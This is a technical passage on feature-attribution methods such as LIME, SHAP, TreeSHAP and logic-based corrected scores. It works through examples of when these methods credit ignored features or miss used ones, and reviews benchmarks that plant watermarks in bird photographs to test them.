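Limiting the number of features shown has a larger effect. For tabular data, the LIME library by default shows at most the ten features with the largest weights in a preliminary fit to all features. If a model uses 25 features, the list's recall is at most 0.4. If a model uses only three of 50 features, the list also includes seven ignored features whose weights were largest by chance, and its precision is 0.3. The theorem about ignored features does not cover this selection step.

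For images, the library's display function highlights the five regions with the largest positive scores by default. A region that counts strongly against the prediction does not appear unless the analyst changes this setting.

### Segments that mix used and ignored pixels

For an image, LIME first divides the pixels into segments, patches of similar colour. It then hides random sets of segments, by default replacing each hidden segment with its average colour. Each segment counts as one feature, so all its pixels share one score. If the model uses a 50-pixel timestamp that lies in a 500-pixel segment, a correct score for the segment also highlights the other 450 pixels, which the model may ignore.

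Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, derived the scores for simple image models. For a linear model, the limiting score of a segment is

βⱼ = sum over its pixels of (pixel's coefficient) × (pixel's value − replacement value).

A segment's score can be zero because positive and negative terms within it cancel. It is also zero if the replacement looks the same as the original, because hiding the segment then changes nothing. This holds for nonlinear models too. For example, if the segmentation separates the white border in the earlier example from the rest of the X-ray, the border's average colour is white, so LIME replaces white with white. The border then scores zero apart from noise, even if it decides the prediction. Replacing hidden segments with black would reveal the border, but black has the same problem with dark regions.

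Garreau and Mardaoui also considered a model that outputs 1 only if every pixel of a certain shape is bright. When the whole shape lies in one segment and black replaces hidden segments, that segment scores 1 and the others score 0. If the shape crosses k segments, each of them scores about 1/2^(k−1) at a large bandwidth, because hiding one segment makes a difference only when all the others are visible. If a watermark crossed ten segments, each would score about 0.002. Of the 1,000 samples the library takes by default, only about one would leave all ten visible.

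The guarantee for ignored features is slightly weaker for images as well. The default image weights depend on the number of hidden segments and are not a product of one factor per segment. With three segments and a model that outputs 1 only when the first two are visible, the fit gives 0.77 to each of these and 0.008 to the third, which the model ignores, even with unlimited samples. This error is tiny compared with the effects of a bad segmentation.

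Those effects can hide a real shortcut. In *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026) applied LIME to a network that sorts scanned pages into types such as invoices and forms. Many pages in the dataset carry identification codes that differ between types, and earlier studies had shown that classifiers rely on them. When each segment was a box around a piece of text, LIME ranked the code first on 15 of 60 pages. With SLIC, a standard method for segmenting photographs, the code was among the top five segments on only 5 of those 15 pages. On the other 10, its average rank was about 39.

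The comparison relies on the text boxes to identify the pages where the code matters, so it does not prove that SLIC was wrong on all ten. Text boxes also did better in a separate test. When Telnoff and colleagues hid segments in order of their scores, the network's confidence fell faster with text boxes than with SLIC. However, text boxes would give no score to the blank margins of a page, even if a model relied on them.

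Smaller segments separate used from ignored pixels better, but they give LIME more coefficients to estimate. Telnoff and colleagues ran LIME repeatedly on the same page and found an average rank correlation between runs of 0.975 for a grid of 16 cells and 0.615 for text boxes combined with a grid of 300 cells.

LIME cannot explain a prediction by hiding patches of an image if the model relies on a property of the whole image, however the image is segmented. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned pictures "retro".

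### Recent work on sampling and bandwidth

Several methods try to get stable scores from fewer samples. Tan, Tian and Li (2023) observed in *GLIME* that a narrow bandwidth gives most samples almost no weight. With 20 segments and a bandwidth of 0.25, their formula gives an image with half its segments hidden a weight of about 10⁻⁷⁰. The penalty term then dominates the fit and pushes every score towards zero, even for used segments. They propose hiding fewer segments in each sample and weighting all samples equally, which leads to the same limit much faster. However, the library's default formula uses cosine distance and gives the same half-hidden image a much larger weight of 0.50.

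*Green LIME* (2025) uses the statistical theory of experimental design to choose samples, and *Informative Perturbation Selection for Uncertainty-Aware Post-hoc Explanations* (2026) describes a method that favours the samples near the input that most reduce uncertainty about the coefficients. These methods should reduce the false scores on ignored features. They cannot detect the model's use of income in the skewed example, because income's score converges to exactly zero as the number of samples grows, and better sampling only estimates that zero more precisely.

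Nobody has found a principled way to choose the bandwidth. *Regional Explanations* (2026) reports that slight changes to it could greatly alter LIME's coefficients on a German credit dataset with 20 features, and that in practice there is no true local importance to compare them with. An analyst can at least rerun LIME with several bandwidths and numbers of bins, and distrust any score that vanishes or changes sign.

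Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026), in *Probabilistic Linear Explanations*, change the fit by allowing at most k nonzero weights and requiring the weighted sum to equal the model's output exactly at the input. The number of samples they need grows only with the logarithm of the number of features, whereas Garreau and von Luxburg's bound grows with the seventh power of that number. Their guarantee covers how well the explanation predicts the model's output on similar inputs, not whether it finds the features the model uses. Requiring an exact match can also violate the dummy axiom. The weighted sum has no constant term, so if a model outputs 0.5 for every input, some feature must receive a nonzero weight even though the model ignores them all.

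Ordinary LIME includes a constant term, β₀, which absorbs any constant part of the model's output. For tables, LIME by construction gives no score to features the model ignores, as long as it samples the features independently, takes enough samples and does not cut the list to a fixed length. It does not similarly guarantee that every feature the model uses gets a score, even for linear models. LIME also never compares the model's outputs with the labels, so a feature independent of the label can still get a score if the model responds to it.

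## What SHAP does with used and ignored features

Like LIME, SHAP hides features and records how the model's output changes, but it averages the changes with a game-theory formula that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953. The formula guarantees that a feature receives a score of zero if hiding it never changes the output. Whether a feature that the model ignores meets this condition depends on what SHAP puts in place of the hidden features.

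### The Shapley formula

Let v(S) be the model's expected output when only the features in a set S are known. Game theorists call v the value function, or characteristic function. With n features in total, the score of feature i is

sᵢ = sum over all sets S without i of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ).

The difference on the right is the change in the expected output when someone who already knows S also learns feature i. The fraction in front is the probability that exactly the features in S come before i in a random order. With two features the formula becomes

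s₁ = ½ ( v({1}) − v(∅) ) + ½ ( v({1, 2}) − v({2}) ).

Here v(∅) is the model's average output and v({1, 2}) is its output for the input being explained. The scores always add up to the difference between the two.

The yes/no model in the section on LIME outputs 1 if exactly one of two answers is "yes". For a person with two "no" answers, v(∅), v({1}) and v({2}) are all ½ and v({1, 2}) is 0, so SHAP gives each feature a score of −¼. If the data also contain 98 unrelated features that the model ignores, SHAP still gives the two answers −¼ each, whereas LIME's default scores for them shrink to −0.0044.

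Exact SHAP scores take a lot of computation because n features have 2ⁿ subsets, which is over a million for 20 features. Most software therefore estimates the scores from a sample of subsets or feature orders.

### Filling in the missing features

A model that takes ten features cannot run on four, so calculating v(S) requires supplying values for the other six. There are two main ways to do this.

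Conditional SHAP draws the missing features from cases that agree with the input on the known ones:

v(S) = E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ].

Marginal SHAP takes the known features from the input and the missing ones from a case chosen at random, whether or not they go together:

v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_rest) ].

For example, if all we know about a loan applicant is that they are 20 years old, conditional SHAP fills in the employment histories of 20-year-olds, while marginal SHAP fills in those of applicants of all ages. When the features are independent of one another, the two methods give the same scores.

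The Shapley formula gives a feature zero attribution if adding it to a set of features never changes v. But v depends on the data as well as the model. Sundararajan and Najmi point out that a feature can therefore change v even if the model f ignores it.

In their example, the model is f = y², which does not depend on the second feature, x. Almost every case in the data has x = 1 and a y that is equally likely to be 1 or 2. A very rare kind of case has x = 5 and y = 5. The average output is about 2.5 and the output for the rare case is 25, which leaves a difference of about 22.5 to explain.

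Under conditional SHAP, anyone who learns that x is 5 can infer that y is 5, so v({x}) is already 25. So is v({y}). The score of the ignored feature is

s_x = ½ (25 − 2.5) + ½ (25 − 25) = 11.25,

and y gets the other 11.25. Under marginal SHAP, learning x has no effect on how y is filled in, so v({x}) stays at 2.5. Then x scores 0 and y scores the full 22.5.

The conditional scores correctly show that x carries as much information about the output as y does in this case, but not which feature the model uses. Sundararajan and Najmi give the example of a fairness audit, where conditional SHAP may give a large score to a forbidden feature that the model does not use, making it look as if the model breaks the rules.

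The same problem appeared in a linear model trained on real data from 442 diabetes patients to predict how far the disease would progress within a year. The training method, Lasso, sets many coefficients to exactly zero, and the model used only three of the ten features: body mass index, blood pressure and one of six blood measurements. Conditional SHAP also gave non-zero scores to the seven ignored features. Baseline SHAP, which takes the missing values from one fixed reference input, gave them zero.

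Correlation may not be the only reason ignored features receive credit, because Sundararajan and Najmi estimated the conditional averages from training cases that matched the patient exactly. If nobody else in the data shares any of a patient's values, any single feature is enough to identify her. Whichever feature comes first in the order then receives the whole difference, so all ten features get the same score. They report that this happened after they added a tiny amount of noise to the data. Even sex, which the model ignores, scored the same as body mass index, which has the largest coefficient. Averaging over patients with similar values reduces the problem, but the scores then depend on how similar the patients have to be.

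### Why marginal SHAP gives an ignored feature zero

Suppose the model ignores feature i. For any set S without i, and any case X that supplies the missing values,

f(x_S, xᵢ, X_rest) = f(x_S, Xᵢ, X_rest).

Averaging the left side gives v(S ∪ {i}) and averaging the right side gives v(S), so the two values are equal. Every difference in the Shapley formula is therefore zero, and so is feature i's score.

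Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues (2023) state this as a lemma in *On Marginal Feature Attributions of Tree-Based Models*. They also show that conditional SHAP gives an ignored feature zero if the feature is independent of all the others. A white border added to X-rays by coin toss would meet this condition, but age would not in a dataset that also contains income.

The two sides of the equation are equal for every case X, not just on average. An analyst who fills in the missing values from only 100 cases therefore still gets exactly zero for an ignored feature, as long as she uses the same cases on both sides. Some SHAP software does not guarantee this zero. KernelSHAP, the general-purpose method in Lundberg and Lee's paper, finds the scores by fitting a weighted regression to the values of v(S). If it uses only a sample of the sets, ignored features can get small false scores, as they do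 in LIME.

Marginal SHAP does not guarantee a score for every feature the model uses. For a linear model with coefficients βᵢ and feature averages μᵢ, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, give the marginal score as

sᵢ = βᵢ (xᵢ − μᵢ).

SHAP explains why a prediction differs from the average prediction. An exactly average income doesn't contribute to that difference, so an applicant with that income gets a score of zero for income, even if the model relies heavily on income.

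For the same reason, two features that a model treats identically can have different scores. Take the model x₁ + x₂, where the features are independent and each is 1 or 2. If 90% of people have x₁ = 2 and 50% have x₂ = 2, a person with x₁ = x₂ = 2 gets a score of 0.1 for the first feature and 0.5 for the second. Sundararajan and Najmi consider this a violation of symmetry. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum reply in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019) that the result is sensible because the more unusual value contributes more to the deviation from the average. Their defence is reasonable, but it means that a feature's score for one person does not directly measure how strongly the model depends on that feature.

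### The dispute over marginal and conditional SHAP

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional averages. Because these are hard to compute, they assumed that the features are independent and used marginal averages as an approximation. Janzing and colleagues argue that SHAP should have been defined with marginal averages, and that researchers who try to estimate the conditional averages more accurately are making it worse.

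Their argument is about causes. They distinguish the true features of a person, such as her age, from the numbers that someone enters into the algorithm. Age and income influence each other and have common causes in the world, but only the entered numbers cause the algorithm's output. To find the effect of one of these numbers, one should set it to a given value and leave the others as they were. In the notation of causal inference, this is

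E[ output | do(X_S = x_S) ] = E[ f(x_S, X_rest) ],

which is the marginal average. Conditioning on an observed age, by contrast, also changes the likely incomes, and so mixes the effect of age with the effect of income. The argument requires no knowledge of how age and income affect each other in the world.

Chen and colleagues think the choice between marginal and conditional SHAP should depend on the purpose. Marginal SHAP is "true to the model" and conditional SHAP is "true to the data". They illustrate the difference with a linear model that predicts death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, using survey data on 25,535 people. The model did not use body mass index, so marginal SHAP gave it no credit. Conditional SHAP gave it some because it correlates with the other features, and their scores became smaller. The conditional scores therefore depended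 on which unused columns the analyst included in the explanation, even though the model stayed the same.

Scoring features that a model doesn't use can be useful. After engineers remove a sensitive feature such as ethnicity, the model's output may still track it through other features, and conditional SHAP would give the removed feature a score. Chen and colleagues note that an ordinary correlation analysis can also detect this.

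They tested both versions on two tasks. In the first, they trained a logistic regression on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender, to predict which borrowers would default. For each applicant, they ranked the features by score and replaced up to ten of them, in that order, with their average values. The predicted odds of default fell much further with the marginal ranking.

This result was almost inevitable because the log odds in a logistic regression are a linear function of the features. Setting a feature to its average therefore changes the log odds by exactly βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ), the marginal score, and no other ranking can do better on this test. The experiment confirms that marginal scores predict the effect of changing a linear model's inputs, but it gives no evidence about more complicated models.

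The second task was to find the genes that determine a response to a drug. Chen and colleagues took measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients, picked 40 genes at random, and simulated a response equal to the sum of those 40 genes' values plus noise. They trained a Lasso model on the data. When several genes are correlated, Lasso tends to select a few and drop the others, including genes that affect the response. Conditional SHAP shares the credit among the correlated genes, and its ranking recovered more of the 40 than the marginal SHAP ranking did.

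A researcher looking for genes wants to learn about biology, so it makes sense here to score a feature that the model ignores. But Chen and colleagues found that marginal SHAP did about as well as conditional SHAP when they replaced Lasso with Elastic Net, a regression method that itself spreads weight over correlated features. Fitting that model took seconds, while the preparatory calculations for conditional SHAP took six hours.

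The main objection to marginal SHAP is that, like LIME, it runs the model on inputs that could not exist. The training data contains no such inputs, so the model's outputs for them may be arbitrary, yet those outputs count towards the scores.

The choice between marginal and conditional SHAP can change the scores greatly. For example, if a model computes 11x₁ − 10x₂ and the two features are always equal in the data, the model outputs their common value on every real input. For an input one unit above the average, marginal SHAP gives the features scores of 11 and −10, while conditional SHAP gives each of them ½. The marginal scores seem to describe large opposing effects in a model that only returns the common value. However, if the features come from separate sensors, one sensor may fail some day. The features could then differ, and the large coefficients would strongly affect the output.

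The definition of a used feature covers inputs that never occur, so marginal SHAP fits both the dummy axiom and the coverage requirement better. It is also the better choice for someone who wants to know whether a model can react to a timestamp. The objection to marginal SHAP is stronger when the analyst cares only about real cases and has good reason to expect the correlations to last.

### Two trees that compute the same function

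TreeSHAP is a fast version of SHAP for decision trees, which reach a prediction through a series of splits such as "is income above 30,000?". When its original variant, called path-dependent, reaches a split on a missing feature, it follows both branches and weights each by the share of training cases that went that way. It therefore needs no separate data to fill in missing features.

Filom and colleagues show that the resulting scores depend on how the tree arranges its splits. Their example has two features between −1 and 1. The output is 2.03 if the second feature is negative. If the second feature is positive, the output is 1 when the first feature is negative and 2 when it is positive. Two trees compute this same function, but one splits on the first feature at the root and the other splits on the second.

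For their choice of training data, the average output is 1.74. For an input with an output of 1, the formula gives these scores:

| Method | First feature | Second feature |
|---|---|---|
| Path-dependent TreeSHAP, tree that splits on the second feature first | −0.49 | −0.25 |
| Path-dependent TreeSHAP, tree that splits on the first feature first | −0.29 | −0.45 |
| Marginal SHAP, either tree | −0.40 | −0.35 |

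For at least 27% of the data, which feature is more important depends on the tree. Filom and colleagues chose the numbers so that the two trees are also almost equally good by the criteria that training algorithms use to select splits. A slight change in the training data could therefore determine which tree an engineer gets, and so which feature looks more important.

Path-dependent TreeSHAP can also break the dummy axiom. It gives zero to a feature that appears nowhere in the tree, but it can give a nonzero score to a feature that the tree splits on even when that feature never affects the output. Suppose a model outputs the value of Y, which is 0 or 1, and another 0/1 feature, X, equals Y in 80% of cases, with each value equally common. If the tree splits only on Y, X scores zero. If the tree splits on X first and then on Y in both branches, it computes the same function, but for a case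 with X = 1 and Y = 1, v({X}) is 0.8 instead of 0.5, and X scores 0.15. A training algorithm would rarely build this tree, since Y is the better first split, but the example shows that whether an ignored feature scores zero can depend on the tree's structure as well as the function it computes.

The other variant, interventional TreeSHAP, estimates the marginal scores from a set of background cases and does not have these problems. It was already the default when Filom and colleagues wrote their paper. Its running time grows with the number of background cases, and the documentation recommended using between 100 and 1,000 of them.

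### A decisive feature with a score of zero

João Marques-Silva, Xuanxiang Huang and Olivier Létoffé criticize SHAP more radically, arguing that even exact SHAP scores can be zero for the only feature that matters for a prediction. In their examples, all features are independent and all values equally likely, so marginal and conditional SHAP agree.

Marques-Silva and Huang (2024), in *Explainability is Not a Game*, imagine a college that uses a model to predict how many extracurricular activities each student will take up. The model has three features: whether the student is an honours student, whether she comes from an urban household, and whether she studies humanities, arts or sciences. It predicts one activity for each honours student. Among the others, it predicts seven for urban arts students, four for non-urban arts students and none for everyone else.

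The student has honours status, comes from an urban household and studies sciences. The model predicts 1 for her because of her honours status alone, and would do so whatever her household or field. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) calculates the SHAP scores for the same tree. The average predictions are as follows.

| What is known about the student | Average prediction |
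|---|---|
| Nothing | 17/12 ≈ 1.42 |
| Household | 5/3 ≈ 1.67 |
| Field | 1/2 |
| Household and field | 1/2 |
| Honours status, with or without the others | 1 |

With three features, the Shapley weights are 1/3 when a feature comes first or last and 1/6 for each of the two sets with one other feature. The score for honours status is therefore

⅓ (1 − 17/12) + ⅙ (1 − 5/3) + ⅙ (1 − ½) + ⅓ (1 − ½) = (−5 − 4 + 3 + 6) / 36 = 0.

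The household scores 0.083 and the field scores −0.5. Together they account for the whole difference of −0.42 between the prediction and the average.

Honours status scores zero because its effects cancel. Learning that she is an honours student lowers the expected number of activities from 1.42 to 1 if nothing else is known, but raises it from 0.5 to 1 if her field is already known.

Such cases also occur in models with continuous outputs. Létoffé and colleagues give a model of two continuous features that outputs x₁ whenever x₁ is at least ½. Otherwise, it outputs x₂ − 2 if x₂ is below ½ and x₂ + 1 if it is not. For the input (1, 1), changing x₂ has no effect on the output, yet x₁ scores 0 and x₂ scores ½. They also describe a model without sudden jumps that has the same scores. In an earlier paper, *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024), they prove that a feature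 with no influence on the prediction at the given input can have the largest score.

### Scores based on what guarantees the prediction

Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé judge SHAP by a definition of relevance from logic. A set of features is sufficient if fixing those features at their present values guarantees the prediction, whatever values the others take. An abductive explanation is a sufficient set that stops being sufficient if it loses any feature. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one abductive explanation, and irrelevant otherwise. For the honours student, the only abductive explanation is her honours status, so household and field are irrelevant.

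Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, conclude that the fault lies in the value function and not in Shapley's formula. Their corrected scores keep the formula but replace the average output with

v(S) = 1 if S is sufficient for the prediction, and 0 otherwise.

In the student example, v(S) is 1 exactly when S contains honours status. Adding honours status always raises v from 0 to 1, and adding any other feature never changes it, so honours status scores 1 and the other two features score 0. If a prediction required two features together, each would score ½. A feature's corrected score is zero exactly when the feature is irrelevant.

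Checking whether a set of features is sufficient can be very slow for a complex model, because the check has to cover every possible input. Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025), in *The Explanation Game*, therefore present nuSHAP, a tool that checks only a sample of inputs. It counts a set as sufficient if every sampled input that matches the input being explained on those features has the same prediction.

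This shortcut can bring back the problem with conditional SHAP. In the y² example, suppose the sample consists of the three kinds of cases in the data. Every case with x = 5 has an output of 25, so x alone counts as sufficient, and so does y. Each then scores ½, although the model ignores x. Sparse data can also cause errors. If a patient shares no values with anyone else in the sample, each feature counts as sufficient on its own, and all features get the same score. Marques-Silva and colleagues acknowledge that explanations from a sample may not fully match the model. A sample that mixes values from different cases, as marginal SHAP does, makes these errors less likely.

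Létoffé and colleagues compared nuSHAP with the SHAP software on 11 datasets, using the inputs that the SHAP software had generated as the sample for nuSHAP. They scored the similarity of the two tools' lists of top features from 0 to 1. The average was 0.84 for iris flowers, between about 0.3 and 0.4 for adults' incomes, and 0 for images of handwritten digits. They describe this as essentially no correlation, which is too strong for the iris data. The comparison shows that the two tools' top features often differ, but not which tool is right about the model.

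### What a local score should measure

In the student example, the model uses both of the "irrelevant" features, household and field. For instance, if a non-honours arts student moves from a non-urban to an urban household, the prediction rises from 4 to 7. Marques-Silva and Huang accept that these features determine which other number the model predicts when it does not predict 1. The features' non-zero SHAP scores therefore do not violate the dummy axiom. The corrected scores, however, give both features zero, so they fail the coverage requirement if F_C contains every feature the model uses anywhere.

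The disagreement is partly about which output to explain. SHAP explains why the model predicts 1 activity instead of the average of 1.42. Field of study helps explain this difference, because a science student cannot be one of the arts students with a prediction of 4 or 7. The critics want to explain why the prediction is 1 rather than any other value. SHAP can address that question too, if applied to a function that equals 1 when the model predicts one activity and 0 otherwise. This function depends only on honours status, so honours status scores ½ and the other features score 0, which agrees with the critics.

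Taking f to be the score of a single class, as Sundararajan and Najmi do, is closer to normal practice in classification than averaging over class numbers. But it does not remove the disagreement. Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, an earlier version of their article, found misleading rankings in a tree whose only outputs are 0 and 1.

The remaining dispute also arises in a simpler model, where a bank approves a loan if the applicant has a high income or a guarantor. Half the applicants have a high income and half have a guarantor, independently of each other. An applicant with a high income and no guarantor gets the loan. SHAP gives her income a score of ⅜ and the missing guarantor −⅛, while the corrected scores are 1 and 0.

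SHAP's negative score correctly explains how the applicant's chance of approval rises from the average of 75% to 100%, since the lack of a guarantor counted against her and her income more than made up for it. The corrected score of zero is also right as an explanation of what guaranteed the decision, because she would have received the loan with or without a guarantor. An auditor checking whether the bank's model takes guarantors into account would learn that it does from the SHAP score but not from the corrected one. The corrected score is more useful to an applicant who asks whether finding a guarantor would have changed her own result.

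As Marques-Silva and Huang observe, SHAP and the corrected scores both start from one input and consider the model's behaviour over all others. It would therefore be too simple to call SHAP global and the corrected scores local. SHAP averages over the other inputs, while the corrected scores require the prediction to hold for every one of them. Corrected scores that cover all possible inputs thus face the same objection as marginal SHAP, that a feature may count as relevant only because of a combination of values that never occurs.

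The criticism is strongest for the zero that SHAP gives to honours status. The model uses this feature, and it decides this student's prediction, so the score is wrong under both the coverage requirement and the logical definition. An exact zero requires carefully chosen numbers. Honours status would score 0.2 if a fifth of the students studied arts instead of a third, and −0.25 if half did. But a score close to zero would mislead a user almost as much, and the sign of the honours score depends on how many other students study arts.

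Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé want researchers to reassess the most significant conclusions that rest on SHAP. Their examples prove that such errors are possible, but don't show how often they occur in trained models. Analysts can check for cancellation while still using SHAP by averaging the absolute changes in v. In the student example, this gives 0.5 for honours status, 0.083 for the household and 0.5 for the field. With marginal filling, ignored features still get exactly zero. However, these unsigned scores don't add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction, and in a linear model, an applicant's income would still score zero if it were exactly average.

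## Whether attributions find features a model is forced to use

Anyone can check the LIME and SHAP formulas by hand on small models. A trained image classifier has millions of adjustable numbers, and nobody can list the features it uses. To test the coverage requirement on such models, Zhou and colleagues changed the data so that a model could become accurate only by using a feature they planted.

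### Why natural data cannot test coverage

A test of coverage has to compare the attribution scores with F_C, the set of features the model uses, but nobody knows this set for ordinary data.

Deletion tests do not require this knowledge, but Zhou and colleagues point out that they fail for a model that outputs 1 if either of two features is active. When both are active, deleting the first doesn't change the output, so the first appears useless. In a second kind of test, researchers delete the highest-scoring features from the whole dataset, train a new model on the rest, and measure the fall in accuracy. But if either of two features is enough for the task and the original model used only the first, the new model can use the second and do equally well, so a correct attribution fails the test.

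Words that people have marked as evidence also can't be used to check whether an attribution finds the features a model uses, because they show what a reader would use. Sarpong and Commey report that methods that do well on tests of the model often miss the words people marked. They value planted shortcuts because it is then known what the model relies on.

### Random labels and a planted watermark

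Planting a feature does not force a model to use it. If someone adds a watermark to every X-ray that shows cancer, a model can still learn to recognise tumours and ignore the watermark. Zhou and colleagues therefore first make the original features less useful, in a step they call label reassignment.

For each image, they keep the label with probability r and switch it otherwise. Suppose a model looks only at the original features, and its answer matches the original label with probability q. Its answer then matches the new label with probability

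qr + (1 − q)(1 − r).

This is a weighted average of r and 1 − r, so it cannot exceed max(r, 1 − r). With r = 0.8, even a flawless radiologist would agree with only 80% of the new labels. With r = 0.5, the new labels are coin tosses, and nobody could expect to get more than half of them right.

The experimenters then add the watermark to every image whose new label is "cancer" and to no others. A model can now reach 100% accuracy by checking for the watermark. Using the original features alone, its expected accuracy could not exceed max(r, 1 − r), so a model above that ceiling must be using the watermark.

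The method extends to more than two classes. A table lists the probability of changing each original label into each new one, and the ceiling is the largest number in the table. If each of three classes keeps its label 60% of the time and changes to each of the other two 20% of the time, the ceiling is 60%. Zhou and colleagues used two classes in all their experiments.

A short calculation, which they do not give, shows how much a model must rely on the watermark. Take an image and consider both versions of it, with the watermark and without. If the model makes the same prediction for both, it has at best a chance of C = max(r, 1 − r) of being right. If c is the fraction of images for which the two predictions differ, the accuracy p is therefore at most c + (1 − c)C, which gives

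c ≥ (p − C) / (1 − C).

At r = 0.5, a model with 95% accuracy must change its prediction on at least 90% of the images when someone adds or removes the watermark. At r = 0.8 the minimum is 75%, and at r = 0.9 it is 50%.

These figures are for expected accuracy, and a model may do better than expected on a particular test set. The chance that a model limited to the ceiling C gets at least n of N test images right is at most

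sum from k = n to N of [ N! / (k! (N − k)!) ] × Cᵏ (1 − C)ᴺ⁻ᵏ.

Zhou and colleagues had 200 test images for each pair of classes. At r = 0.5, a model that ignores the watermark has about a 1.5 × 10⁻⁴⁴ chance of getting at least 190 of them right, so luck cannot explain an accuracy of 95%. An accuracy of 60% is less clear evidence, because such a model has about a 0.3% chance of getting at least 120 right. The check also weakens as r rises. At r = 0.9, a model that ignores the watermark has up to a 0.8% chance of reaching 95%.

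### Where the scores should fall

The effective region of a planted change is the set of pixels it alters. A correct map does not always highlight the watermark in a watermarked image and something else in any other image. Zhou and colleagues explain why with an example in which positive images have a watermark along the top edge and negative images have one along the bottom.

A model could learn to look only at the top edge and predict "negative" whenever that edge is empty. For a negative image, the correct map would then highlight the empty top edge and not the watermark at the bottom. An evaluator who expects the visible watermark to be highlighted would reject this map.

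The evaluator should therefore accept scores anywhere in the joint effective region, which contains every position that any of the planted changes could alter, regardless of which change was applied to the given image. In the example, this region covers both edges. If a watermark can appear anywhere inside a rectangle, the region is the whole rectangle, even for images without a watermark.

The guarantee applies to the region as a whole, not to every pixel in it. *AttributionLab* shows this with a network trained on two images, each with one object in the centre and another near the edge. The network classified both images correctly, and still did so when given only the edge objects, but did no better than chance when given only the central ones. An evaluator who expected a map to highlight both objects would have wrongly penalised it for omitting the central one. *AttributionLab* lists Zhou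 and colleagues among those whose data cannot guarantee which features a network learns. This objection affects them less than it affects tests of recall, because the attribution share doesn't penalise a map for omitting part of the region.

Zhou and colleagues also write that features outside the joint effective region "absolutely cannot contribute to the high performance". This is too strong for some kinds of planted change. Suppose the experimenters dim the centre of every positive photograph. A dark centre may mean that they dimmed it or that the bird is black, and the surrounding pixels can help a model tell which. At r = 0.5 these pixels carry no information about the label on their own, but they are useful in combination with the centre. A correct map could therefore give them part of the total attribution. The surroundings matter much less when the planted feature is printed text.

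### Faults in two earlier benchmarks

Two earlier groups had also planted features in natural images, but without reassigning the labels. Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, pasted objects such as dogs and backpacks onto photographs of ten kinds of scene. For one series of models, they added a dog to every training image of some scene classes and varied the number of classes. They expected a good method to score the dog higher when it appeared only in bamboo forests, and so was a strong clue to the scene, than when it appeared in every scene and gave no information about which one it was.

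Zhou and colleagues object that the scenery always identifies the scene, so a model could ignore the dog even when it is a strong clue. Yang and Kim had tested whether this happened. When only bamboo forests had dogs in the training images, removing the dog reduced the model's accuracy on bamboo forests from 97% to 78%. When at least seven of the ten classes had dogs, removing it made almost no difference. Zhou and colleagues reply that the first model had never seen a bamboo forest without a dog in training, so its errors might come from the unfamiliar input. This makes it hard to tell how much the model relied on the dog in normal images. But its predictions did change when the dog was removed, so the model used the dog under the definition of a used feature.

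The second benchmark has a more serious fault. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) put all birds in front of a sky and all dogs in front of a bamboo forest. Their model classified empty backgrounds with 97% accuracy, so they concluded that an ideal map would give all of its score to the background and none to the animal. Zhou and colleagues trained a model on the same data, and it achieved high accuracy on the backgrounds alone, the animals alone and the two together. The model could therefore have been using both, in which case a map that highlights the animal is correct.

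The background also contains information about the animal. If a map highlights everything except the dog, the edge of the highlighted region is the dog's outline, and a network may be using that outline.

The results depended heavily on which map counted as ideal. Adebayo and colleagues compared 15 methods with two reference maps, using a measure of visual similarity on which 1 means identical. VarGrad, which records how much the gradient varies when noise is added to the image, scored 0.075 against the map that gives the animal no weight. It scored 0.98 against the other map, which weights the background by the method's own scores for the same background without the animal. This second map therefore tests a method's consistency more than its correctness. In a later paper, Adebayo and colleagues noted that the 2020 benchmark is also limited because it assumes the evaluator already knows about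 the shortcut.

### Bird photographs with planted changes

Zhou and colleagues applied their procedure to photographs of birds. They first trained a network to find which pairs of species it confused most, such as the common tern and Forster's tern. They then collected 1,200 new photographs of each species from Flickr, using 1,000 for training, 100 for validation and 100 for testing. The models were ResNet-34 networks, a standard 34-layer design, and their weights started from random values instead of values learned on other images.

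Each model had to deal with one of five planted changes:

- blur outside a central circle
- a gradual dimming of the centre
- a shift of colours in a vertical stripe
- random pixels in a vertical stripe
- a watermark with the text "IMG" and four random digits, somewhere inside a rectangle

All five could occur by accident when people collect images from different cameras and websites. Zhou and colleagues set r to 0.5 and applied the change only to positive images. They trained 100 models, and 70% exceeded 95% accuracy on the test images. For these models, they expected nearly the whole attribution to fall inside the joint effective region.

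They tested five methods: the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, GradCAM, LIME with its default segments, and GradientSHAP. SmoothGrad averages the gradients of 50 noisy copies of the image. GradCAM builds a coarse map from the responses of the network's last image filters. GradientSHAP approximates SHAP by averaging gradients at points between the image and a set of background images, and all the "SHAP" results in the paper come from this approximation.

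No method consistently came close to a share of 100%. SHAP did best, with an average share of 69% for regions that covered 40% of the image on average. A map with equal scores everywhere would have reached 40%. A typical pixel inside the region had a score about 3.3 times as high as one outside. This difference is visible, but it is a poor result for the method because the model's accuracy comes entirely from the planted change. The results also varied with the kind of change, so a method that finds watermarks may miss a shift in colour.

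If a network's output never depends on a pixel, the gradient for that pixel is always zero, and so are its scores from the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and GradientSHAP. Scores outside the region, including 31% of SHAP's total, therefore mean that the networks' outputs did respond to those pixels, if only slightly. As the white border and watermark examples showed, such responses can make up a large part of the total score without ever changing a prediction. The low shares may therefore accurately describe the networks' outputs but still be a bad guide to where the networks' accuracy comes from, which is what an inspector looking for a shortcut wants to know.

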